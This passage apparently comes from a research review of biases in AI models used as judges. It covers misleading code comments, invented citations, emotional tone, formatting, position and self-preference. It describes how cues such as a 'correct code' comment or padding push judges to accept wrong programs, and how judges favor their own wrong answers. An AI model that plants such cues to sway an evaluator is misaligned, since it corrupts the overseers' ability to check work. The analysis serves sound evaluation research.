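| One unused function | 81.5% | 41.2% | 65.3% | 21.5% |

Of the cues that helped a program, the comment "correct code" had the strongest effect. Anyone can write it above any program, so it is not evidence that the program is correct, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted more than twice as many incorrect programs with it. The effect on Llama 3.1 70B was even larger. In Python, the comment raised its acceptance of correct programs from 49% to 83% and of incorrect programs from 17% to 42%.

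Claims of expertise had much less effect. GPT-4o's accuracy changed by at most 4.3 points in C++, Python, Java and JavaScript, usually in the program's favor, while the changes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B had no consistent direction. A comment saying that a beginner wrote the code had a larger effect, and reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance of correct JavaScript programs by 18.8 points.

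GPT-4o's largest loss in accuracy, 26.7 points, came from comments that misdescribed the task. In one example, a program that calculates a greatest common divisor has the comment "Make an empty tuple". The judge seems to have trusted the comments over the code, and so rejected correct programs. This is a kind of deference, but it doesn't favor confident answers, so the 26.7-point loss doesn't measure authority bias. A wrong comment is also a fault in a program, though not one the judge had to assess.

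Moon and colleagues also tested needless complexity by adding unused functions to programs. Adding one function had no consistent effect. In a further test, they added up to eight to Python programs judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash. With eight, the judge accepted 89% of correct programs instead of 80%, and 53% of incorrect programs instead of 37%. These programs were more than five times as long, so we can't separate the effect of apparent sophistication from that of length.

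The task was hard for these judges even without any cue. GPT-4o accepted more than a third of the incorrect Java programs in their original form. This difficulty may partly explain why the comments misled the judges, as it may partly explain the effect of padding on the smallest Qwen3 model. The study appeared in 2026 but tested older models, so we can't tell from it whether such comments still mislead current ones.

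### Invented citations

The October 2026 rerun of CALM by Lukassen and colleagues does cover current judges, but it tests a different sign of authority, an invented citation added to one of two answers. For 150 of the preference pairs, GPT-4-Turbo invented a book, a web address and a quotation from a famous person to support each answer. Lukassen and colleagues generated new citations because most of those in CALM's released file belong to other questions, apparently through a mix-up.

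Ye and colleagues used CALM and found that language-model judges favor answers with citations. In the rerun, only GPT-3.5 Turbo still favored them. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer.

| Judge | No citation | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% |
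| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% |

All five judges from 2026 avoid the answer with the invented citation. GPT-6.1 Sol avoided that answer in 94% of cases when it was the worse one and in 73% when it was the better one. Without a citation, it agreed with the dataset's preference 59% of the time, so the citation predicts its verdict much better than the quality label does. The rise in agreement from 59% to 94% when the worse answer has the citation therefore doesn't reflect better judgment.

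Decision models react in the same direction, though somewhat less strongly. The median decision model chose the better answer 66% of the time without a citation, 81% with the citation on the worse answer and 41% with it on the better one. Invented quotations changed the most verdicts. When the better answer contained one, the median decision model kept 65% of its verdicts, compared with 76% for a book and 78% for a web address. Of the eight decision models, only Clef Flash did not meet the threshold for a bias when the better answer had the citation.

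This distrust may not be a bias, because an invented source is a defect. It can mislead readers who trust it and waste the time of those who look it up. A human editor would be right to mark down one of the examples, which concerns the stages of a bird's life. The answer is "The bird leaves its nest", with an added quotation, supposedly from a 1994 interview, in which Nelson Mandela praises this step as a metaphor.

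If so, the label "better answer" may no longer be accurate after the edit. Some of the preference pairs may have been close to begin with, and adding a fabricated source to one of two similar answers could reasonably change which one a judge prefers. That change would be harder to defend if the answer with the added source were plainly wrong.

On the other hand, the judges couldn't look anything up. They may have recognized the implausible citations as invented, or they may distrust any citation attached to a simple answer. In the second case, they would also penalize an honest answer that names a real source, which would be a serious fault in a judge of medical or legal advice. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only a test with real citations could settle this. Such a test could compare answers that cite real sources that support them, real sources that don't, and invented sources.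 A judge whose distrust is justified should penalize only the last two.

The results for GPT-4o also suggest that "authority bias" is not a single tendency, and that a judge may resist one claim of authority but be swayed by another. GPT-4o marked down invented citations in the rerun but was more likely to accept a program with the comment "correct code". However, the tasks differ in several ways, including that one is pairwise and the other pointwise.

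### Emotional tone

Tone produced the largest changes in the rerun. GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten both answers to 150 of the mathematics and science questions in cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones. It was told to keep the content, length and conclusion the same. The angry version of an answer about the price of two cars begins, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" and then reaches the correct total of $160.

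The median language-model judge of 2026 chose the better answer 97% of the time in its original tone and 30% of the time after an emotional rewrite. GPT-6.1 Sol fell the most, from 94% to 18%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell the least, from 97% to 42%. The judges of 2024 did no worse after the rewrite. GPT-4o fell from 99% to 38%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 87% to 71%.

The median decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The eight models ended between 22% (Kev 4B) and 49% (Solar Decide), all worse than a coin toss. Most cues in the rerun mainly change close verdicts, but a change of tone also reverses verdicts that a decision model was confident about.

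Rewriting the worse answer had almost no effect on either kind of judge. This test could hardly detect a penalty for emotional answers, but it would have detected a preference for them. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo showed one, and it was slight.

The table shows how many verdicts survived each tone when it was applied to the better answer.

| Tone of the better answer | Median language-model judge of 2026 | Median decision model |
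|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 56% | 67% |
| Sad | 25% | 31% |
| Angry | 20% | 38% |
| Fearful | 24% | 27% |

Tone may not account for all of this, because the rewrites may also have removed the better answer's advantage in clarity. The angry answer about the cars also insults the person who asked, and a judge that has to consider helpfulness may reasonably prefer a calm answer, even a clumsy one. But the cheerful rewrites reversed 44% of the median language-model judge's verdicts, which is harder to justify because cheerfulness is rarely a fault in an assistant.

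The judges also largely agreed on which rewrites to reject. When an emotional rewrite changed the verdict of one 2026 language-model judge, it changed the verdict of another in 81% of cases, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. This overlap could be because some rewrites damaged the text more or because some had a stronger tone.

Another result from the rerun shows that lost clarity is an incomplete explanation, at least for decision models. Lukassen and colleagues also asked these models about each of the six criteria in the prompt separately. With an emotional tone, the probability that the rewritten answer was better fell by an average of 0.26 when the question named helpfulness and 0.25 when it named accuracy. (These averages include rewrites of the worse answer, which had little effect.) Yet both answers reach the correct result before and after the rewrite,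 so the probability should have been close to 0.5 both times when the question was about accuracy. Asking about accuracy separately did not stop the tone from affecting the models' judgments of it.

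## Do judges mistake good presentation for correctness?

If an angry tone can make a correct answer seem less accurate, good presentation may make a wrong answer seem right. People may call an answer legible because of its formatting, its fluency or its reasoning. Formatting is the answer's layout, such as headings, bullet points and bold type. Fluency is the quality of its language, including grammar, vocabulary and the conventions of a profession. Reasoning is legible when it is easy to follow, so that a reader can check each step.

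Clear layout, fluent and precise language, and easily followed reasoning can all be real merits. Numbered steps help someone assemble a bookcase, a court ruling needs precise legal terms, and a student learns more from worked mathematics than from a bare result. But an answer can have all these merits and still be wrong. A judge of correctness should give no credit for layout or language, and credit clear reasoning only if the steps are sound.

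### Formatting

Soumik tested formatting with the same five judges that compared original and expanded answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions in two versions with the same content, one with markdown headings, lists and bold type and the other in plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie, which was the correct verdict.

The style score is the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the other version. The score for expanded answers likewise subtracts one version's share from the other's. The last column below comes from a subset of 30 pairs.

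| Judge | Style score, all topics | Style score, mathematics | Style score, creative writing | Chose markdown, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |

Soumik calls style the dominant bias in this panel, which is true of four of the judges, but Llama's preference for expanded answers (+0.44) was slightly larger than its style bias. An earlier version of the paper reported style scores from 0.76 to 0.92, and the range is now 0.10 to 0.76. The scores may have fallen because the original pairs always put the markdown version first, and the revision added the reversed order.

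The judges might prefer markdown because it is easier to read. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer read the 30 pairs and chose the version they would rather use. They chose markdown 57% of the time and agreed on 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. These two readers had no clear preference, while four of the five judges had a strong one. But two people, one of them the author, can't represent readers in general. They also saw the markdown displayed as headings and bullets, whereas a language model normally receives the symbols that produce them.

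Every judge's preference for markdown was weaker in creative writing, where headings and lists are less useful than in a mathematical solution. This suggests that the judges weren't responding only to the amount of markdown. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version in every mathematics comparison, even though the prose version contained the same solution.

A score of +1.00 means that a judge always prefers markdown, but the preference may be slight. As with hedges, a slight preference can decide nearly every comparison between two equally correct answers. None of these pairs contained a wrong answer, so we can't tell from them whether good formatting would outweigh an error. The tests also date from April to June 2025, before any of the 2026 judges existed.

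### Style against substance

An older study, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), did compare the effects of style and errors. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues examined Arena-Hard, the benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares each model's answers with a baseline. They took the answers of their top-performing model, a fine-tuned version of the small model Llama 3 8B, and damaged them in different ways. To make the answers wrong, they changed one important fact in each, for instance by saying that something was never true when the original said it always was. GPT-4o-mini made the stylistic changes and was told not to change the facts.

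GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, to save money. The model's score fell by 13% when its answers contained the factual errors. It fell by 8% when the language was bland and repetitive, 63% when the answers were as short as possible, and 96% when they were sarcastic.

These changes differed in size. The researchers altered one fact in an answer that might contain dozens, while the sarcastic rewrite affected the whole text. Shortening an answer can also remove useful detail. And the judge may have given wrong answers high scores because it failed to detect the errors, not because it gave them little weight. A more capable judge could detect those errors without giving correctness any more weight.

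Feuer and colleagues asked four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for an overall preference and for separate preferences on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the models being tested, the average correlation with the overall preference was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

The figure for style is striking, but it doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts. A judge that already prefers an answer may then praise its style, particularly as "style" is a vague criterion. The judge's own opinion of correctness was also closely related to the overall result, but good style could have influenced that opinion.

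The study also compared judges' preferences with results on tests that have known answers. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with public votes on Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of such tests. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only eight models, and a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.9.

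Feuer and colleagues therefore built a larger comparison, SOS-Bench, from 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They again concluded that judges' preferences did not track these qualities. This is a good reason not to cite a high Arena-Hard score as evidence that a model is safe or knowledgeable. The result is weaker evidence that the judges are biased, because a benchmark of open-ended requests may legitimately measure something else, such as how useful people find the answers.

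Later results support the finding about tone but not the general claim that judges neglect correctness. In Lukassen and colleagues' rerun of CALM, the 2026 judges still judged correct answers less favorably after an emotional rewrite, much as GPT-4o-mini did with sarcastic ones. But some judges have become far better at recognizing which of two answers is correct.

### Fluent legal writing

Professional language is a particular risk because many readers take it as a sign of expertise. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the qualifying exam for the Polish National Board of Appeal, which decides disputes over public contracts. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Bielik, a much smaller model trained mainly on Polish text. Unlike human candidates, the models could search legal commentary and earlier rulings.

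In the written part, each model drafted a ruling on a new case. The official examining committee graded the three drafts by its usual standards. GPT-4o then graded them using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. To pass, a candidate must score at least 50 of 100 points and make no cardinal error, a mistake so basic that it disqualifies the ruling.

| Author of the ruling | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Legal provisions (of 30), committee | Legal provisions (of 30), GPT-4o | Style and language (of 10), committee | Style and language (of 10), GPT-4o |
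|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 8 |

All three rulings failed, and all contained cardinal errors. Some cited provisions that don't exist or don't apply. GPT-4.1 invented a legal problem that was not in the case and supported its argument with irrelevant rulings. Yet its draft looked so much like a real ruling that even the committee at first thought it was sound, and one examiner commented that it "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

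GPT-4o would have passed all three drafts with high marks. The largest disagreement was over the use of legal provisions, for which the committee gave every draft zero and GPT-4o gave every draft 28 of 30. GPT-4o also rated the drafts about equally, with grades at most 5 points apart, while the committee's grades differed by up to 29 points.

A professional style, which briefly fooled the experts, does not easily explain the high grade GPT-4o gave Bielik's draft. The committee found that draft incomprehensibly terse and more like an outline than a ruling, and gave it only 3 points for language. GPT-4o gave it 8 for language and 85 overall. Its overall grade exceeded the committee's by 77 points, compared with 51 for GPT-4.1's much more polished draft. If polish had caused the high grades, we would expect the gap to be larger for GPT-4.1's draft.

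The study shows that GPT-4o's grades were badly wrong in a specialized field, even with the correct analysis available, but it doesn't isolate fluency as the cause. GPT-4o may instead have been a lenient grader that could not follow the law well enough to tell the drafts apart. The study also covers only three drafts and one judge model from 2024. A better test would ask experts to write correct and incorrect rulings, each in a polished and a plain version.

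### Reasoning that is easy to follow

Clear reasoning should help a judge find errors by showing where an answer went wrong, but it could also persuade the judge to accept a bad answer it would otherwise doubt. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied both possibilities by showing raters an answer with or without its written justification and asking whether the answer was correct. The raters were three small language models and, in one experiment, 19 undergraduates.

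That experiment used 40 competition mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that were right.

| Rater | Answer only | Answer and justification |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Language models, brief reasoning first | 85.0% | 90.8% |
| Undergraduates | 83.6% | 80.9% |

When the models have to answer at once, the large apparent gain from seeing the justification partly reflects how Zhu and colleagues chose the problems. They sorted answers by whether a model's immediate verdict without the justification was right and took equal numbers from each group, so accuracy without it was almost guaranteed to be near 50%. The second row, where the judge could work through the problem before answering, is more informative. That judge did about as well without the justification as the hurried judge did with it, and seeing the justification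 raised its accuracy by about 6 points.

The undergraduates did slightly worse with a justification, but each gave only eight verdicts with one and eight without, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The justifications didn't help them much, at least on problems they could already check.

Other experiments tested whether justifications helped raters catch wrong answers they had accepted without one, the cases where clear reasoning would be most useful. On a set of school arithmetic problems, raters caught 71.7% of these errors when they saw justifications from the open model Tulu 3.1 8B after it was trained on example answers. After the model was further trained on preferences between answers, they caught 60.2%.

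Zhu and colleagues suggest that the preference training made the reasoning behind wrong answers more fluent, which removed signs of error. Alternatively, the training may have stopped the model from making obvious mistakes, leaving errors that were harder to spot however they were written. A similar explanation could account for their finding that justifications from stronger models were often less useful for catching errors. To tell these explanations apart, one could have the model justify the same mistake before and after the training.

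They also had justifications rewritten in different styles, without adding information, and found that this did not help raters judge correctness. So in practice, reasoning helps a judge when it contains something to check. A judge learns little about whether an answer is right from a smooth explanation that skips the doubtful step.

### Can current judges find the correct answer?

JudgeBench, a 2024 benchmark, tests this ability with pairs of answers, only one of which is objectively correct. Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on 350 of these pairs in March and April 2026. Results for eight of the judges appear below, with their agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench for comparison.

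| Judge | JudgeBench, accuracy | JudgeBench, kappa | MT-Bench, agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 0.841 | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 0.782 | 85.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.4% | 0.720 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 0.606 | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6% | 0.325 | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 0.309 | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 0.283 | 84.1% |

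Kappa measures agreement with the correct labels beyond what chance would produce, so random guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy of 96.4% should give a kappa of about 0.93 on a balanced choice between two answers, but its reported kappa is lower. Claude Opus 4.6 has a higher kappa than Gemini despite its lower accuracy. One likely reason is that the two measures treat ties or unusable verdicts differently. The accuracy figures for the best judges may therefore be a few points too high.

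Even so, the best judges of early 2026 are much better at this task than GPT-4o. Seven of the 21 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, ran without their usual reasoning and might score higher with it. But the benchmark has been public since 2024, so some of its problems may be in the newer models' training data.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro are less than 2 points apart in their agreement with people, but they are about 30 points apart on correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench and second to last on JudgeBench. Agreement with human preferences, which made these judges popular, is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge can recognize a correct answer.

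The small penalty for factual errors (13%) in the experiment by Feuer and colleagues probably reflects the judge's limited ability as well as a preference for style. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in that test, picks the wrong answer in about a third of JudgeBench pairs, so it probably missed many of the altered facts.

### When the more informative answer is wrong

A judge can also prefer an answer that it could recognize as wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. One question asked for the name of a park. One answer correctly said that the picture doesn't show the name, while the other gave an invented name and claimed that it was carved on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, but when it had to answer the question itself, it said that the name could not be determined.

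Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias. They define informativeness as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. GPT-4o, without seeing the image, judged which answer in each pair was more informative. The study treated the answer preferred by people who saw the image as the correct choice.

On the main benchmark, the more informative answer was right in 68% of the pairs, and several judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were more than 65% accurate. Zou and colleagues then removed pairs until the more informative answer was right in exactly half. With the same judges and kinds of question, accuracy fell to about 55%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

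We can reproduce this drop with simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of pairs in which the more informative answer is right, *a* the judge's accuracy in those pairs, and *b* its accuracy in the others:

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

A judge that ignores the image and always picks the more informative answer has *a* = 100% and *b* = 0%. It scores 68% on the original benchmark and 50% on the balanced one. For GPT-4o, *a* was 85.3% and *b* was 26.3%, so the formula gives 66.4% on the original benchmark and 55.8% on the balanced one. Both are close to the scores Zou and colleagues measured.

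The crude rule thus does slightly better than GPT-4o on the original benchmark, without using the picture. Removing the picture lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only one percentage point. The next table adds a hypothetical judge that is right 62% of the time regardless of which answer is more informative.

| Pairs in which the more informative answer is right | Always picks the more informative answer | GPT-4o | Imaginary judge |
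|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 68% | 66.4% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 55.8% | 62% |
| 32% | 32% | 45.2% | 62% |

The imaginary judge comes last on the original benchmark and first on the other two. The judges are the same in every row, and only how often the cue is right differs. GPT-4o does worse than chance once the more informative answer is right in fewer than about 40% of pairs. Someone who chose a judge by its score on the original benchmark could easily choose the wrong one for a task in which detailed answers are often false.

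Length explains only part of the effect. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points lower when the more informative answer was wrong, and still 44.6 points lower in pairs of nearly equal length. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that judges respond to the information in longer answers, but here that information was often false.

The prompt may contribute to the problem. It asks judges to consider accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, and a false answer can appear to meet four of these five criteria. Still, the human annotators used the same criteria and preferred the less informative answer in 32% of the pairs. GPT-4o both labeled informativeness and was tested as a judge, which is somewhat circular, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B also had large gaps, of 41 and 53 points. The study appeared in 2026 but included no judge released that year, so newer models may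 do better.

The formula also applies to other cues and to high scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong in 3.6% of JudgeBench pairs. If the better-presented answer is correct in half of the pairs, the judge must be right in at least 92.8% of those where presentation misleads. But if the better-presented answer is correct in 90% of the pairs and all of the judge's errors fall in the other 10%, its accuracy in those misleading pairs is only 64%, with the same overall score. To rule this out, an evaluator has to report accuracy separately for the pairs in which the cue favors the wrong answer.

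## Do judges favor an answer for its position or its author?

Rewriting an answer to test the effect of length, tone or presentation may also change its quality. A test of position avoids this problem because the experimenter gives the judge the same two answers again in the opposite order. A preference for one position is therefore a bias, whatever quality the judge is meant to measure. The only complication is that some verdicts also change by chance.

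### Swapping the answers

Early judges often changed their choice when the order of the two answers was swapped. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed three models pairs of news summaries in both orders. GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and a small version of Llama 2 in 89%. A judge that guessed at random would reverse its choice half the time, so the Llama 2 model must have chosen mostly by position.

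Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Judging the Judges* shares its main title with Soumik's, collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on 22 tasks. They measured whether a judge repeats its verdict on the same prompt (repetition stability), whether it keeps the verdict when the answers swap places (position consistency) and whether it leans toward one position (preference fairness). Position bias varied widely between judges and tasks and was not due to chance. It depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers and little on the length of the prompt's parts.

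This makes sense, because order should affect a verdict less when one answer is clearly better. The decision models in the October 2026 rerun of CALM show this pattern directly because they report how sure they are. Lukassen and colleagues found that most cues, including position, reversed 30% of the verdicts that a decision model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Position bias therefore matters most when two models are about equally good, which is when people most need a benchmark to tell them apart.

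The rerun also found less position bias in the newer judges. Swapping the answers changed the verdicts of the two judges from 2024 more often than expected by chance, by 37 points for one and 21 for the other. For the five judges from 2026, the excess was at most 6 points, and none of them met the threshold for a bias.

All eight decision models showed position bias, although the prompt told them to ignore the order. The excess was 8 points for TypeSafe's Jev, one of the least affected, and 24 for Together AI's Tev1. Perplexity Decider has the bias even though the language model it is built on, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly reacts to order. Fine-tuning may have brought the bias back, or it may come from the different form of the request or the lack of a written explanation. Lukassen and colleagues' design can't separate these possibilities.

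In a July 2026 audit, Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in LLMBar and found that the four MiniMax judges changed between 11.7% and 14.7% of their verdicts. The newest, MiniMax-M2.7, had the highest rate of the four. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32%. Across all eight judges, the more accurate ones changed fewer verdicts.

These are raw rates, though, so we can't compare them directly with the excess. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9.3% of its verdicts on CALM's preference pairs when given the same prompt again. With an excess of only 6 points, it would change about 15% after a swap. So the MiniMax judges may be no more biased than the 2026 judges in the rerun. But Yang and colleagues used a setting that keeps random variation low, so part of the effect is probably real.

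The raw rate still matters to anyone who uses the verdicts. If one answer is correct and the verdict depends on the order, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. A judge that changes 14.7% of its verdicts can't average more than about 92.7% accuracy over both orders, even if it judges every other pair correctly. Asking in both orders at least shows which verdicts are unreliable.

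### Recognizing one's own text

Self-preference is harder to isolate. Zheng and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that it is difficult to disguise who wrote an answer without changing its quality.

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether judges prefer their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. In one version it had to pick the better summary, and in the other it had to pick the one it had written.

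The quality verdicts give evidence of bias even without human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 50% of the time. If both judged quality correctly, these shares would add up to 100%. They add up to 120%, so at least one model overrates its own summaries. Panickssery and colleagues found a total above 100% for every pair of models.

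The models could also recognize their own summaries to some extent. GPT-4 picked out its own 73.5% of the time, but Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of the two GPT models. Recognition was weaker when the models saw one summary at a time. In that setup, GPT-4 rarely labeled any summary as its own, even those it had written.

To find out whether recognition causes the preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries better. Each training example showed two summaries of one article and asked which one the model had written. After training on 500 articles, both models were right more than 90% of the time on new articles. The researchers then asked the trained models which summary was better, a question the training had not covered. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship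 was roughly linear. It also held when the training and the test used different news datasets.

The researchers checked two other explanations. Any fine-tuning might have had this effect, so they trained further copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length, vowel count or readability. These copies showed the same relationship between recognizing their own text and preferring it. The training might also have made the models write better summaries, which would justify the preference. But the judges did not systematically favor the trained models' summaries over those of the originals.

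A simpler explanation is that a model that learns to pick its own summary when asked who wrote it may also pick that summary when asked other questions about the same pair. The unrelated tasks don't rule this out, because none of them rewards the model for picking its own text. Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference.

### Familiar text

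Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that judges overrate text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. A text has low perplexity for a model when the model gives each next word a high probability. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model wrote it by choosing words to which it gave a high probability. A judge could therefore favor its own text without recognizing it.

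They first measured self-preference in eight early judges, using Chatbot Arena conversations in which a person had chosen between two models' answers. Their measure applies the same fairness condition that Saito and colleagues had used for length. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight judges.

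Mistakes in the human labels could account for much of that gap, as with Saito and colleagues' measure. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so even a few mislabeled pairs would make up a large share of those it appeared to lose. If GPT-4 always judged correctly and people chose the wrong answer in 5% of pairs, the measured gap would still be about 36 points.

Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often judges and people chose each answer. Four of the six open models they tested reacted to perplexity more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, these four chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. If they had also favored their own text for another reason, such as recognizing it, they should have chosen it more often.

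The familiarity explanation has gaps. OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities for GPT-4, so the test leaves out the judge with the largest measured bias. Another judge, oasst-pythia-12b, reacted strongly to perplexity but slightly underrated its own answers overall, which the explanation doesn't predict. Text can also be predictable because it is clear and conventional, so some of the preference for it may be justified.

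If judges favor their own answers because they recognize them, hiding an answer's author should help only as far as it also hides the author's style. If they favor them because the writing is familiar, they will also favor other models that write like them, so a judge could be unfair even in a benchmark that includes none of its own answers.

### When the judge's own answer is better

A strong model often writes better answers than its competitors, so as a judge it should often prefer its own. If it picks its own answers in 90% of comparisons, they may be better that often. News summaries and chat answers are poor material for testing whether a judge is biased toward its own answers, because there is no independent way to establish which answer is better.

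Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with answers that a program can check: 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (from MMLU) and a set of programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven open models answered the questions, and each then compared its answers with those of the same seven competitors, judging every pair in both orders. The most informative pairs have only one correct answer. In these pairs, a judge's preference for its own answer is legitimate if that answer is correct and harmful if it is wrong.

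When the strongest judges, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, preferred their own answer, it was usually the correct one. This was true more than 95% of the time on MATH500 and between 81% and 89% of the time on the other two sets. Models that solved more of the problems were also more accurate judges.

But when the strong judges' own answers were wrong, they usually still preferred them to correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 86% of such cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. The rates for Llama 3.2 3B, a much weaker model, were 33% and 30%.

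Both results can hold at once because strong models are rarely wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 pairs and the wrong one in 5, and the judge prefers it in 93 of the 95 and 4 of the 5. Its self-preference is legitimate in 93 of 97 cases (96%), but it favors itself in 80% of the cases where it made a mistake. The problem would hardly show in a benchmark score, but it would show in a system that relies on a model to catch its own errors.

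How often a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one also depends on which model wrote the correct one. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer in 21% of cases when the correct answer came from GPT-4o, but in every case when it came from Llama 3.2 1B. A judge that simply favored its own answers should do so against both models. Perhaps a very weak model's correct answers often come with poor explanations, which make them look wrong.

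The harmful rate has a more general problem. The questions a strong model gets wrong are hard for it, and it judges the answers with the same limited understanding that produced its mistakes. It might therefore accept a wrong answer from any author.

### Comparing a judge's mistakes with other models' mistakes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this directly. They start with a question that the judge got wrong and another model got right, and record the probability with which the judge prefers its own wrong answer. Then they replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model and repeat the comparison against the same correct answer. The question is as hard as before, but the judge no longer has an answer of its own to prefer. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference:

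self-preference = P(judge prefers its own wrong answer) − P(judge prefers another model's wrong answer)

They applied this method to four earlier studies, including those by Chen and colleagues and Panickssery and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in total. For open-ended tasks, where no answer is simply wrong, they used answers that other language models had rated as worse. On average, 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. In half of the experiments, the remainder was no longer statistically significant.

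The table shows some of the results. The fourth column follows from the other two.

| Task | Judge | Prefers its own wrong or worse answer | Prefers another model's | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 51.1% | +2.8 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
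| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| MATH500 | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | GPT-4 | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 69.0% | −22.2 |

The reduction varies widely between judges. The average matches the plain mean of the percentage reductions in the 50 experiments that don't involve news summaries, so a judge with half a billion parameters counts as much as one with 72 billion. Larger judges kept much more of their self-preference after the correction. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models showed none, while the 14-billion-parameter version kept 9.2 points and the 32-billion-parameter version kept 11.9, more than half of its original figure. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B each kept about a third. Developers tend to use large models as judges, so it would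 be misleading to tell them that 90% of self-preference is an artifact.

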